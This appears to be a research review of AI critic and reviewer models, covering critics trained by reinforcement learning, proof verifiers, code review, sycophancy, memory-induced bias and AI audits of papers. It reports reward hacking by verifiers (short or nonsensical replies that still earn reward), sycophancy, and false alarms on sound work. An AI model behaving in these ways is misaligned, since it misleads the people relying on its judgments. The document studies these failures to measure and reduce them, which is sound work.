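A developer can train a critic without relying on raters by testing the revisions that follow its critiques. The critic comments on a piece of code, another model revises the code in response, and the critic gets a reward if the revised code passes a set of tests.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic in this way on 18,820 programming problems, first on example critiques that a model had written after seeing the test results, and then by reinforcement learning. The table shows the results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, as percentages of all problems. The trained critic did not see test results when it wrote its critiques.

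| Critique | Solved after revision | Wrong solutions corrected | Right solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | | |
| Untrained critic | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Untrained critic that sees test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
| Critic trained on example critiques | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Same critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| Same, after three rounds of critique | 15.15 | 8.12 | 0.85 |

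Training on examples made the critic better at prompting corrections, but its critiques also turned so many correct solutions into wrong ones that there was no net gain over the untrained critic. Reinforcement learning raised the number of solved problems to the level an untrained critic reached when it could see the test results. Even after three rounds, about 85% of the problems remained unsolved.

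The reward does not depend on whether the critique correctly describes the bug, so a critic could earn it by writing out a better solution or telling the other model to start again. The example critiques in the first stage suggested starting again for solutions that failed completely. That may be good advice for a programmer with a broken program, but it would tell an author little about what is wrong with an argument.

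The reward's design also affects how readily a critic objects. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared several rewards on school-level word problems. One gave a reward of 1 whenever the revised answer was right. Another gave 1 when the revision corrected a wrong answer, but only 0.2 when a right answer stayed right.

Suppose objecting to a wrong answer gets it corrected 30% of the time, and objecting to a right answer gets it changed to a wrong one 30% of the time. Under the reward that treats all right answers alike, objecting raises the expected reward only if the answer is more likely wrong than right, whereas under the reward that favours corrections, it does so whenever the chance of an error exceeds one in six.

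The results largely matched this arithmetic. The reward for any right answer produced a conservative critic that seldom turned right answers into wrong ones but corrected few wrong answers. The reward that favoured corrections produced an aggressive critic that did both more often. Each critic got better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

Xi, Huang and colleagues therefore trained their critic in two stages. They first rewarded it only for correctly judging whether the answer was right, then added a reward for successful revisions. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this gave a gain of 9.02% on the kinds of task used in training and 5.70% on others.

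Other developers have combined the same two goals. In *RefCritic* (2025), training on example critiques improved the model's critiques but did not make them thorough. Rewarding the model for both correct verdicts and useful revisions worked better. The critic could also identify the wrong step in ProcessBench solutions, although it was never trained on labels showing which step was wrong. *ReCrit* (2026) bases the reward on whether the answer was right before and after the critique, with a separate value for each of the four combinations. This resembles the bonus for progress that Kumar and colleagues used to train a model to correct itself.

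### Verifiers trained to judge proofs

A proof written in ordinary mathematical language can't be checked by running it, so the reward has to come from judgments that people have made or checked. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, obtained many such judgments with little human labor. They collected proofs, many written by models, and had three models judge each proof five times in total. They kept only the proofs on which all five judgments agreed. People then checked samples from each type of proof, and the researchers discarded any type on which the models agreed with people too rarely. This left 20,904 examples, and the models agreed with the human checkers 94.3% of the time on average. The checking took under 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 hours to label every proof by hand.

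The reward during training depended only on whether the final verdict, valid or invalid, matched the label. A verifier that guesses is right about half the time, so training can reinforce poor reviews that happen to reach the right verdict. Yang and colleagues found that early in training, the verifiers tended to accept proofs after a superficial reading, and the usual training method strengthened these short replies more than the long ones that diagnosed an error. Later, some verifiers began to repeat phrases or write nonsense but still sometimes ended on the correct verdict. To counter these problems, the researchers adjusted how much each reply counted according to its length and withheld the reward from replies that another model judged incoherent.

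Training improved the largest verifier, which has 32 billion parameters, from 72.5% to 82.4% on 238 proofs that people had labelled. Accepting every proof would have scored 59%. The trained verifier also outperformed larger models without such training, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash at 74.5%. Much of the gain carried over to proofs from other collections. On one of these, a verifier with 8 billion parameters rose from 59.3% to 67.5%. All these scores count only the verdict, so they measure detection.

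A model can correctly reject a proof for the wrong reason. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had experts examine 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems and record fatal errors, minor errors and suggested corrections. They then tested general-purpose models on the same proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but its analysis agreed with the experts' on only 55.1% of the invalid proofs. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on a wrong or incomplete reason.

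Kong and colleagues trained a verifier to match the experts' reasons as well as their verdicts. They used about 2,000 expert annotations and about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired by following the experts' suggestions. Without the repaired proofs, most of the training proofs would have been faulty, and the verifier might have learned to reject nearly everything. During training, another model compared each of the verifier's analyses with the expert's and gave a higher reward for closer agreement.

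Kong and colleagues run the verifier eight times on each proof and accept the proof only if all eight checks find it valid. If the checks were independent and each had a 30% chance of noticing a particular error, eight checks would catch it 94% of the time. But if each check had a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound proof, eight checks would reject it 15% of the time. Because the checks come from one model, they will miss some of the same errors, so the gain will be smaller.

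On proofs it had not seen in training, the full method scored 82.1 on an F1 measure that combines accuracy on valid and invalid proofs, clearly beating GPT-5.5. This score also counts only verdicts. The best general-purpose model's score of 65.1 on the 888 proofs required correct reasons too, so the two scores aren't comparable.

### Code reviewers in daily use

Programmers usually submit changes as a *pull request*, a proposed set of edits that someone reviews before they are added to the program. OpenAI and Anthropic now have models review almost all of their own pull requests, and sell the same service to others. Both have published figures from this work.

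OpenAI's Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, chose precision over recall, because programmers ignore a reviewer that keeps raising false alarms. They want each comment to be worth the reader's time, which they express as

*PS* − *V* − (1 − *P*)*F* > 0,

where *P* is the probability that the comment is right, *S* is the cost that a correct comment saves, *V* is the cost of checking it, and *F* is the damage done by a false alarm. If a real bug would cost 60 minutes, checking takes 10 and a false alarm does 20 minutes' worth of damage, a comment is worth making when it is more than 37.5% likely to be right. For a bug that would cost only 15 minutes, the figure is about 86%, so a reviewer should be much surer before it mentions a small problem.

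The reviewer can read the whole code base and run the code. In tests, this helped it find more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The share was 46% for pull requests written entirely by a model. The writer and the reviewer were versions of the same underlying model, so they may miss the same things. In a separate test on known bugs, giving the reviewer less time to reason also reduced its recall more on model-written code than on human-written code. That test included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it could not measure what both the reviewer and people had missed.

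Trębacz and colleagues also found that a critic used in training should behave differently from one that writes for people. Oversensitivity is acceptable in a verifier that scores a model's code during training, since no person reads its criticisms. A critic tuned to provide a training signal may therefore raise too many false alarms for an author who wants comments on a draft.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a system in which several agents look for bugs in parallel and then try to filter out false alarms. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced it. The system found something in 84% of pull requests that changed more than 1,000 lines, with 7.5 issues on average. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. In one case it flagged a one-line change that would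 have stopped users from logging in to a service, and the engineer said they would not have caught it.

These figures come from companies with a product to sell, and neither the share of comments people act on nor the share they mark as wrong is the same as precision. An engineer may ignore a false alarm without marking it, or make a harmless change to satisfy a mistaken comment. A correct comment may also describe a problem too small to fix. Still, the figures show that working programmers find many of the comments worth acting on. They don't measure recall, because nobody knows how many bugs the reviewed code contained.

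### Trials of people judging with and without a model

Critic models are meant partly to make people's judgments more accurate, and the most direct test is to compare those judgments with a known answer. McAleese and colleagues did this with competition programs. Contractors saw two solutions to a problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running either. Critiques made no significant difference. The pairs were hard because the researchers had sampled many solutions to find them, and the critic missed most of the bugs.

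*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger set of trials at Google DeepMind that tested which parts of a model's output help people judge whether single sentences from an AI's replies are accurate. Across 1,918 sentences, a model that searched the web and wrote out its reasoning was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people. On the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote among several people.

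Jain and colleagues then gave separate groups of people different parts of the model's output on those sentences. People who worked alone were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw the model's search results and the passages it had picked as evidence were right 73.3% of the time. No other version significantly improved accuracy, including one that presented two opposing arguments.

The versions with the model's reasoning and verdict failed because people followed the model too readily. When the model was right, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right about 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people who worked alone. When the model was wrong, they did worse than people who worked alone. Seeing only the evidence raised accuracy to 79.3% when the model was right and did not lower it when the model was wrong.

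In a later round, when the raters had more practice, those without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences. Showing raters the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the model's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy. A trial with beginners may therefore overstate how much a critic helps an experienced reviewer.

A critique usually contains a verdict and an argument for it, much like the form that misled people in these trials. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a person given a persuasive explanation may defer to the model every time. A very small case in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) hints at the same effect in peer review. Four people who rated a paper with the help of one shared AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the four original reviewers had given it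 3, 6, 6 and 8. The ratings may have been closer together because the critique was right, or because everyone had read the same text.

By contrast, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, had a model criticize the reviews. In a randomized trial at a large machine-learning conference in 2025, about half of more than 44,000 reviews were eligible for comments from a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. It pointed out vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews clearer and more informative. Thakkar and colleagues designed the system not to suggest new points, so the trial shows that reviewers accept a model's help in stating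 their objections, but not whether they found more flaws.

### From code to prose

Much of the evidence on trained critics applies only partly to essays, because essays can't be run or tested like code. A programmer who doubts an objection can often check it by running the code. Tests also make it possible to train a critic on the results of its advice without asking people to rate that advice.

Planting errors carries over best, because it works for any kind of text. Saunders and colleagues did this with summaries, and the rise from 27% to 45% is good evidence that a trained critic can help people find flaws in prose. But an argument about what a government should do has no original text to check it against, as a summary does. The choice of planted errors also affects what the critic looks for. CriticGPT learned to leave out kinds of bug that were rare among the planted ones, and a critic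 of essays might likewise learn to look for the flaws that contractors find easiest to insert.

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) uses a judge instead of tests, and rewards a critique when the judge prefers the revised answer to the original. This works for any text, but the critic then depends on the judge's taste. The judge may prefer a revision that reads more smoothly even if the critique found no real flaw, and may prefer the original to a revision that honestly weakens a conclusion.

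Models already critique prose well where experts can check their objections against a detailed text. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists examined reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals and judged 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers to be correct. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. An author who asks several AI reviewers for comments will therefore get fewer independent opinions than reviews.

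The hardest problem for training is disagreement about what counts as a good critique. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed much more about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about whether it was a good critique overall. Saunders and colleagues found that workers comparing two critiques of a summary agreed only about 75% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They doubt that critiques make sense as a training signal for subjective tasks, where raters' preferences differ. They suggest that a critic could still help with these tasks by raising many possible objections, from which each reader picks the ones that matter to them.

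## Experiments on what changes a model's verdict when the argument stays the same

Essays on strategy rarely come with an agreed list of flaws against which to score a model's critique. Researchers can still test whether the model is responding to the argument. They give it the same text twice, changing only a detail that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound, such as the author's name, and compare the two critiques. If the verdict changes with the name, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong.

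Comparing a model's verdicts on two versions of the same argument measures bias without an answer key, though it doesn't reveal which verdict is mistaken. The model also has to judge each version several times, because its judgments vary from run to run. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had models review the same ten papers ten times each. The standard deviation of a single paper's scores was about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 1.24 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. If Gemini 3.5 Flash reviewed two versions of a paper once each, a one-point difference in scores could easily be chance.

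### A saved note and forty sound arguments

Some AI assistants keep notes about the user in a memory file, which the system loads at the start of later conversations. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested whether a note from one conversation changes a model's judgments in another. In the first conversation, a user described a setback, such as a failed exam, caused by lenient feedback, and complained that people had reassured them instead of correcting them. The model had a tool for saving notes and a neutral reminder to use it, and each model wrote ten notes. In a new conversation, with or without one of these notes, the model then commented on an argument the user claimed to have written.

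Forty of the arguments were sound, but matched arguments from a collection of known fallacies in topic and approximate length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 each rated all 40 as sound. With the same instructions, they flagged 37 and 36 of 40 fallacious arguments, respectively. Sonnet 4.6 also read the critiques, and the researchers counted a false alarm only when a critique asserted a flaw, not when it raised a doubt.

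One argument held that a company could serve existing and new customers at once, instead of choosing between them, because customers' preferences lie along a spectrum. Without a note, Claude Opus 4.7 asserted a flaw in none of ten runs. It found the evidence vague but praised the argument for rejecting a false dichotomy. With notes, it asserted a flaw for all ten. One note came from a student who had asked for strict feedback after a bad semester. With that note, Opus 4.7 called the rejection of the dichotomy a straw man, a distortion of an opponent's view, because nobody had proposed a binary choice. But the argument doesn't attribute the binary choice to anyone, so it doesn't distort anyone's view, though a strict reader might fairly ask who had proposed it.

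All five Claude models showed the effect. Without notes, none of them asserted a flaw in more than 4% of the sound arguments. With notes, the rate was 64.5% for Sonnet 5, 60.5% for Opus 4.7, 53.9% for Fable 5 and 45.8% for Opus 4.8. Sonnet 4.6 also raised far more false alarms with notes, though fewer than the other four. GPT-5.6, the only model from another company, changed only slightly.

These rates make an objection almost useless as evidence of a flaw. Without a note, Fable 5 named the fallacy in about 81% of the fallacious arguments, so an objection from it multiplied the odds that an argument was flawed by roughly 20 or more. With a note asking for rigor, an objection would less than double the odds, even if the model caught every fallacy.

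The notes also lowered grades on mathematical proofs. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 had saved ten notes recording that a user wanted harsh criticism of their arguments. It marked down an olympiad proof with six of the ten notes, although human graders had given the proof full marks. It objected that the proof never established a lower bound, but the proof needed only the upper bound, which it did establish. Without a note, Sonnet 4.6 supplied the lower bound itself and marked the proof correct all ten times.

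Liang and colleagues also tested the opposite case, with users who were upset and asked for kindness. The resulting notes made models more lenient. Sonnet 4.6 missed 29.3% of the wrong mathematical solutions instead of 22.0%, and 26.2% of the fallacies instead of 21.0%. After a user asked for kindness over a failed exam, Opus 4.7 approved a probability calculation that reduced 66/1326 to 12/221 instead of 11/221. It missed the error with nine of its ten notes, compared with two of ten runs without a note.

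Some of the change is defensible, since a student who asks for strict feedback presumably still wants it next week. The note could reasonably make a critic blunter or lead it to mention smaller weaknesses, but it is no reason to find a fallacy in a valid argument. The experiment also can't show how often this happens in practice, because the conversations were scripted and the system always loaded the note, whereas real assistants choose among many notes built up over months.

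### The user's stated opinion

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to move its answer towards the user's view regardless of the merits. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured it by adding a remark to a question that suggested one answer or its opposite. They varied how certain the user sounded. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their score is

*S* = log₁₀(share of "yes" answers when the user suggests yes / share of "yes" answers when the user suggests no).

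If a model answers yes 60% of the time after the first remark and 20% after the second, *S* is log₁₀ 3, or about 0.48. A model that ignores the remark scores 0. On 500 contested questions from debate websites, Llama 4 Scout averaged 0.64 and Gemma 3 averaged 0.66, which corresponds to answering yes more than four times as often after the first remark as after the second. The effect was larger when models chose the better of two written answers. On that task, Mistral Large 3 averaged 1.35, a factor of about 22, and even the least affected model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.25.

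Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on the contested questions also depended on the user's opinion, but it tended to disagree with the user. When the user sounded certain, its score was −0.35, meaning it answered yes less than half as often when the user was sure of yes as when the user was sure of no.

Bhalla and Gligorić allowed only one-word replies, so they measured verdicts, not written critiques. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) comes closer to the situation of an author asking for comments. It compared models' independent judgments of opinion posts with their replies to the people who wrote them. In the replies, disagreement often softened into partial agreement, and partial agreement often became full agreement or no position. Models rarely went from disagreement to full agreement. A model commenting on an author's draft will therefore probably weaken its objections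 more often than reverse them.

Newer models resist some kinds of pressure but not others. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal choices, such as which job to take. When the user said they had settled on an option, agreement rose by 24 points on average and increased in all but one model. When the user ended the question with "right?", many recent models agreed less than they did with a neutral question. Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less with "right?" but 14 points more with "maybe?". Parikh concludes that these models react to the form of the request and are not discounting the user's preference in general. A developer who tests for sycophancy with one phrase may therefore miss sycophancy that another phrase triggers.

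### The author's name and the paper's presentation

A model may favour a text because it believes it wrote the text, likes the named author's reputation, or finds the text similar to its own writing. Experiments with false labels can fail to separate the first two causes. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes an experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which three commercial models scored blog posts with true, false or missing author labels. The name "Claude" raised scores and the name "Gemini" lowered them. Claude therefore seemed to favour itself and Gemini seemed to mark itself down, but both models may have been responding to the reputations of the two names.

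*Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) tests whether models favor their own family's writing even when the label is neutral. Its researchers used pairs in which judge and writer came from different model families to estimate how generous each judge was and how well each model wrote. All the judges except Claude Sonnet scored their own family's texts higher than these estimates predicted, and Claude Sonnet scored them lower. Texts labeled with a human name also scored higher than texts labeled with a model's name. Effects on single documents can be larger than the averages. In an earlier round, Claude scored a text about chess 0.77 points higher when the label named a rival.

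The evidence for self-preference is mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examines data on which models chose which models' writing and finds that models share a preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. If that is right, having one company's model write a draft and another's review it won't avoid the bias. This preference is separate from models' blind spot for their own errors, which Tsui measured.

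Presentation can also change a model's verdict. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared AI reviews of papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference before and after changes to the papers that left the science the same. The AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average, a finding Ananya (2026) covered for *Science News* in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. The increase is about as large as the run-to-run variation of the steadier models, so an editor with a single review couldn't detect it, but it could still change the decision on a borderline paper. Good writing also influences human reviewers, and this comparison doesn't show whether it influences AI reviewers more.

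### Wording that invites objections

Asking "what is wrong with this?" suggests that something is wrong. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested a related change of wording on more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution. One prompt asked only whether the code met its requirement. Another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked the model to explain any "no" and then fix the code. The table gives percentages for HumanEval, one of the paper's three sets of tasks.

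| Model | False alarms, yes or no only | False alarms, with explanation | False alarms, with explanation and fix | Bugs missed, yes or no only | Bugs missed, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
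| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 17.1 | 6.1 |

With the longest prompt, every model rejected more correct code and missed fewer bugs than with the shortest. For GPT-4o this wasn't worth it, because its rejections became much weaker evidence of a bug. A rejection multiplied the odds of a bug by about 3.7 under the short prompt but only about 1.4 under the long one. The long prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so GPT-4o can't have found these supposed faults by working through an explanation first. Apparently, asking it to justify a "no" and fix the code was enough to make it answer "no" more often.

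In nearly half of their explanations for rejecting correct code, the models claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would fail. In another 14%, they cited a requirement that the task never stated. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Models trained to critique code, such as CriticGPT, also invent bugs. The five models tested are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may raise fewer false alarms.

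On some other checking tasks, models are too lenient instead. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) reports the mistakes 14 models made when deciding whether a program had a certain property, such as safe use of memory. In 1,069 cases a model passed a program that violated the property, and in 148 cases a model flagged a program that satisfied it. These are counts, not rates, so part of the imbalance could come from the mix of programs. The AI reviewers that Baumann and colleagues tested were also lenient. GPT gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude 6.1, while human reviewers averaged 4.3. Whether a model is too harsh or too lenient depends on the task and the request as well as on the model.

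When a model's verdict changes, its reasons may change too. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026) added scoring guidance to the prompt. When the guidance corrected a score that had been too low, the new review of the same paper usually contained more praise and less criticism. A long list of weaknesses can therefore reflect the model's score and isn't necessarily independent support for it.

### How well the remedies work

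Neutral wording helps, but it is hard to know which wording is neutral. Parikh asked models about the same choices in three ways, none of which stated the user's preference, and they agreed 31%, 48% or 71% of the time, depending on the wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judging prompts with the same meaning, running each 20 times on ten questions. The majority verdict differed between the prompts on several questions.

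Telling a model to be objective doesn't reliably work. Bhalla and Gligorić found that an instruction not to be sycophantic did little for most models and made Llama worse. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), two such instructions cut the share of positive feedback on arguments from about half to 14% and 27% in one set of tests. The percentages suggest that the tests used only about 22 arguments, and less praise doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. In the same tests, the models' advice still followed the user's framing at least 93% of the time. When a model critiques strategic arguments, accepting the user's framing may do more harm than a friendly tone.

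Bhalla and Gligorić had more success by prompting the model to consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. With ten worked examples of this reasoning in the prompt, Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02 when users sounded most certain. Haiku 4.5 already leaned against the user and moved further in that direction. This prompt also let the models reason in writing, while the plain instruction allowed only a one-word answer, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning.

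Repeating the critique removes random variation but not bias. If each score is off by a fixed bias *b* plus random error with standard deviation *σ*, the typical error of an average of *k* scores is

√(*b*² + *σ*²/*k*).

With a bias of 0.45 points and a standard deviation of 0.5, the typical error is 0.67 for one review and 0.48 for the average of ten, and averaging more reviews can't bring it below 0.45. In the business example, ten runs with ten different notes would all have given the wrong verdict.

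*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) shows the same limit with real ratings. A model rated papers up to five times, and a score of 6 or more counted as a recommendation to accept. Agreement with the true decisions stayed barely above chance (a kappa of about 0.05) however many ratings were averaged, because the model rarely gave low scores. Moving the cut-off so that the model rejected a realistic share of papers raised kappa to 0.29 with a single rating. A user who knows roughly how many texts deserve rejection can therefore gain more by ranking them than by averaging repeated ratings.

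Consistent verdicts can also be wrong. *Into the Unknown* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra gave a research submission the same overall grade in all four runs 86.5% of the time, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5, but warns that a consistent judge can still disagree with experts. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 AI agents, some instructed to attack the claim, unanimously agreed that the OpenSSL software had a security flaw, but a single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

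Hiding the author's name removes the effect of labels but not a model's preference for model-like prose, and an author who asks for comments on "my argument" still reveals whose it is. Presenting the text as a third party's, in a conversation without saved notes, is an easy precaution. Liang and colleagues always presented the argument as the user's own, so their experiment can't show whether a note would have done less harm if the argument had been anonymous.

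The most informative remedy is to include texts known to be sound. Jin and Chen's correct programs and Liang and colleagues' 40 arguments exposed false alarms that would have looked like careful criticism if all the texts had been faulty. A user can do the same by giving the model a few sound arguments similar to the draft in length and subject, with the same prompt and notes. If the model criticizes them as readily as the draft, its objections are weak evidence that the draft is flawed.

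A handful of controls can reveal a severe bias but can't rule out a moderate one. A critic that flags 26% of sound texts will flag none of ten controls about one time in twenty. With 40 controls, the same is true of a critic that flags about 7% of sound texts. Someone also has to establish that the controls are sound, and for their 40 arguments Liang and colleagues relied on the agreement of two models.

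## Audits of published papers by AI

Researchers can also run a model over unaltered published papers. The errors it finds are ones that people made and reviewers missed, but nobody has a complete list of the errors in these papers. Checking the model's flags can therefore measure its precision but not its recall. If nobody checks the flags, the audit measures only how often the model flags something.

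Models have found faults in decades-old papers and reference databases, according to Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026). An audit's credibility depends on what it counts as an error and who checked the results.

### Mistakes in machine-learning papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR. One copy of GPT-5 read each paper and listed its mistakes. A second copy rechecked the list, dropped items it considered false alarms, and marked a mistake as "potentially substantive" if it could change the results or mislead a typical reader.

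The instructions limit both copies to objective mistakes, meaning those with a clear right-or-wrong answer, such as a wrong calculation, an invalid step in a proof or a table that contradicts the text. The checker may not comment on novelty, writing quality or the choice of experiments.

In one audit of 2,500 published papers, an AI system flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 of them and an average of 4.66 per paper. Slightly more than half of the flagged mistakes were in mathematics or formulas.

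| Venue | Flags per paper, earliest year | Flags per paper, 2025 | Papers with a potentially substantive flag, all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 | 30.8% |
| ICLR | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 | 23.8% |
| TMLR | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 | 36.0% |

Bianchi and colleagues checked the flags in 60 papers, which they drew at random from those with a potentially substantive flag and divided among themselves. They confirmed 263 of the 316 flags, a precision of 83%. They had also built the tool, and their sample left out the nearly three-quarters of papers with no potentially substantive flag. Precision could well be lower in those papers, because papers with one serious mistake probably contain others.

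To estimate recall, the team planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers that its members had co-written. The checker found 60% of them. If both figures held for all 2,500 papers, a typical paper would contain six or seven objective mistakes, and the checker would find about four. This estimate is rough because the recall figure comes from planted mistakes.

Bianchi and colleagues conclude that papers are getting worse. Longer appendices don't explain the trend, because the number of flags at NeurIPS also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages. More false alarms could explain some of it, since the team reported one precision figure for all years combined, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. If NeurIPS papers had the same number of real mistakes in 2025 as in 2021, the checker's precision would have had to fall from 83% to about 54%.

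Most of the confirmed mistakes are small. One paper, for example, gives 500 optimization steps in the text and 1,000 in a table.

A few of the errors are serious. A 2021 paper claimed to prove that its method never gives two different graphs the same code. The checker flagged a step in the proof, and the human reviewer then built a counterexample to the theorem. The method pools each point's value before and after processing. In one graph, the two points have the values 0 and 2, which processing turns into 1 and 3. In the other, processing turns 1 and 3 into 0 and 2. Both graphs have the pool 0, 1, 2, 3, so they get the same code and the theorem is false.

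The 53 false alarms often came from the conversion of the PDF into text. In one case the conversion lost a square root sign, and the checker flagged the resulting formula, which was wrong but did not appear in the paper. In another false alarm, the checker flagged a paper's use of the letter Z for a quantity that other papers usually call something else, even though the paper had defined it precisely.

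The checker and the human reviewers agreed less about which mistakes matter. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker classified 76 as potentially substantive and the reviewers classified 86, but both classified only 62 that way. The reviewers also disagreed with each other about this, so the percentages in the table's last column are less reliable than the counts of flags.

The checker also suggested 207 fixes for 240 confirmed mistakes, and people judged 157 of the fixes correct. That is 75.8% of the proposed fixes, which is the figure the paper reports, and 65% of all 240 mistakes.

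### Counterexamples to theorems

MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics, had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of recently posted papers and search for explicit counterexamples, which are specific cases where a theorem fails. A further step checked each counterexample and sorted it by severity.

Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich who worked on the search, describes it in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). An "edge" case is a literal gap in a theorem whose intent is clear. A theorem that involves dividing by *n* without excluding *n* = 0 would presumably qualify. A "minor" error has a simple repair, and a "major" one requires reworking a central claim.

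| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Edge | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The percentages for major errors correspond to 39 papers in the older group and 2 in the newer one. If the older rate still held, a group of 137 papers would include two or fewer with major errors about 1% of the time, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

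Gehrunger thinks the likely reason is that some authors now run an AI check before they post a paper and fix what it finds. Many colleagues have told him they do this. He adds that recent papers are partly AI-generated, and a model may have more trouble finding errors in an argument that a model wrote. In August and September 2026, over a quarter of new papers acknowledged using AI.

The model may be finding fewer errors in newer papers because authors are fixing them, or because it misses errors in AI-written arguments, in which case the papers may be no better. The search can't distinguish between these explanations because its recall is unknown. The breakdown by severity slightly favours the first. Major errors fell by about 75%, minor ones by 47% and edge cases by 21%, as one would expect if authors repaired the serious problems and left the edge cases alone. But the 75% figure rests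 on only two papers. Planting the same errors in human-written and AI-written proofs would be a better test.

In a larger audit, *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) ran an automated system on over 37,000 mathematics papers and reported errors in 9.6% of those on numerical analysis, 6.5% of those on geometric topology and none of the 93 on category theory. At the topology rate, about six of those 93 would have had errors. Category theorists may make fewer mistakes, or the system may be worse at finding theirs. Rivin suggests that results in category theory are easier to analyze automatically. The abstract mentions no expert check of the reported errors, which makes the rates hard to interpret. The differences between fields could also reflect how readily the system flags each style of writing.

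The share of papers found to have an error depends even more on the definition of an error than on the field. In these three counts, the share is 99% if any objective mistake counts, 64% if only a counterexample to a main theorem counts, and 6% if the counterexample must damage a central claim.

Small audits cover fewer papers, but a specialist can check every flag properly. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in research areas that interest him. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five mistakes were real. Some were theorems that have counterexamples as stated.

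One of the five papers was Castillo-Ramirez's own. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol flagged that the proof of a theorem he had published in 2023 misdescribed certain mathematical objects. According to its response, the theorem still seemed to hold with the correct description. His co-author had independently noticed the same problem a few months earlier. Five flags are a small sample, and Castillo-Ramirez says he doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

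### The 872 astrophysics errors

In November 2026 Casey Handmer announced on X that an audit using Claude Opus 5.5 had found nearly 1,000 major errors in widely cited astrophysics papers, most of them still uncorrected. The audit's website listed 872. Handmer said the project had indexed about 150,000 papers and audited 50,000.

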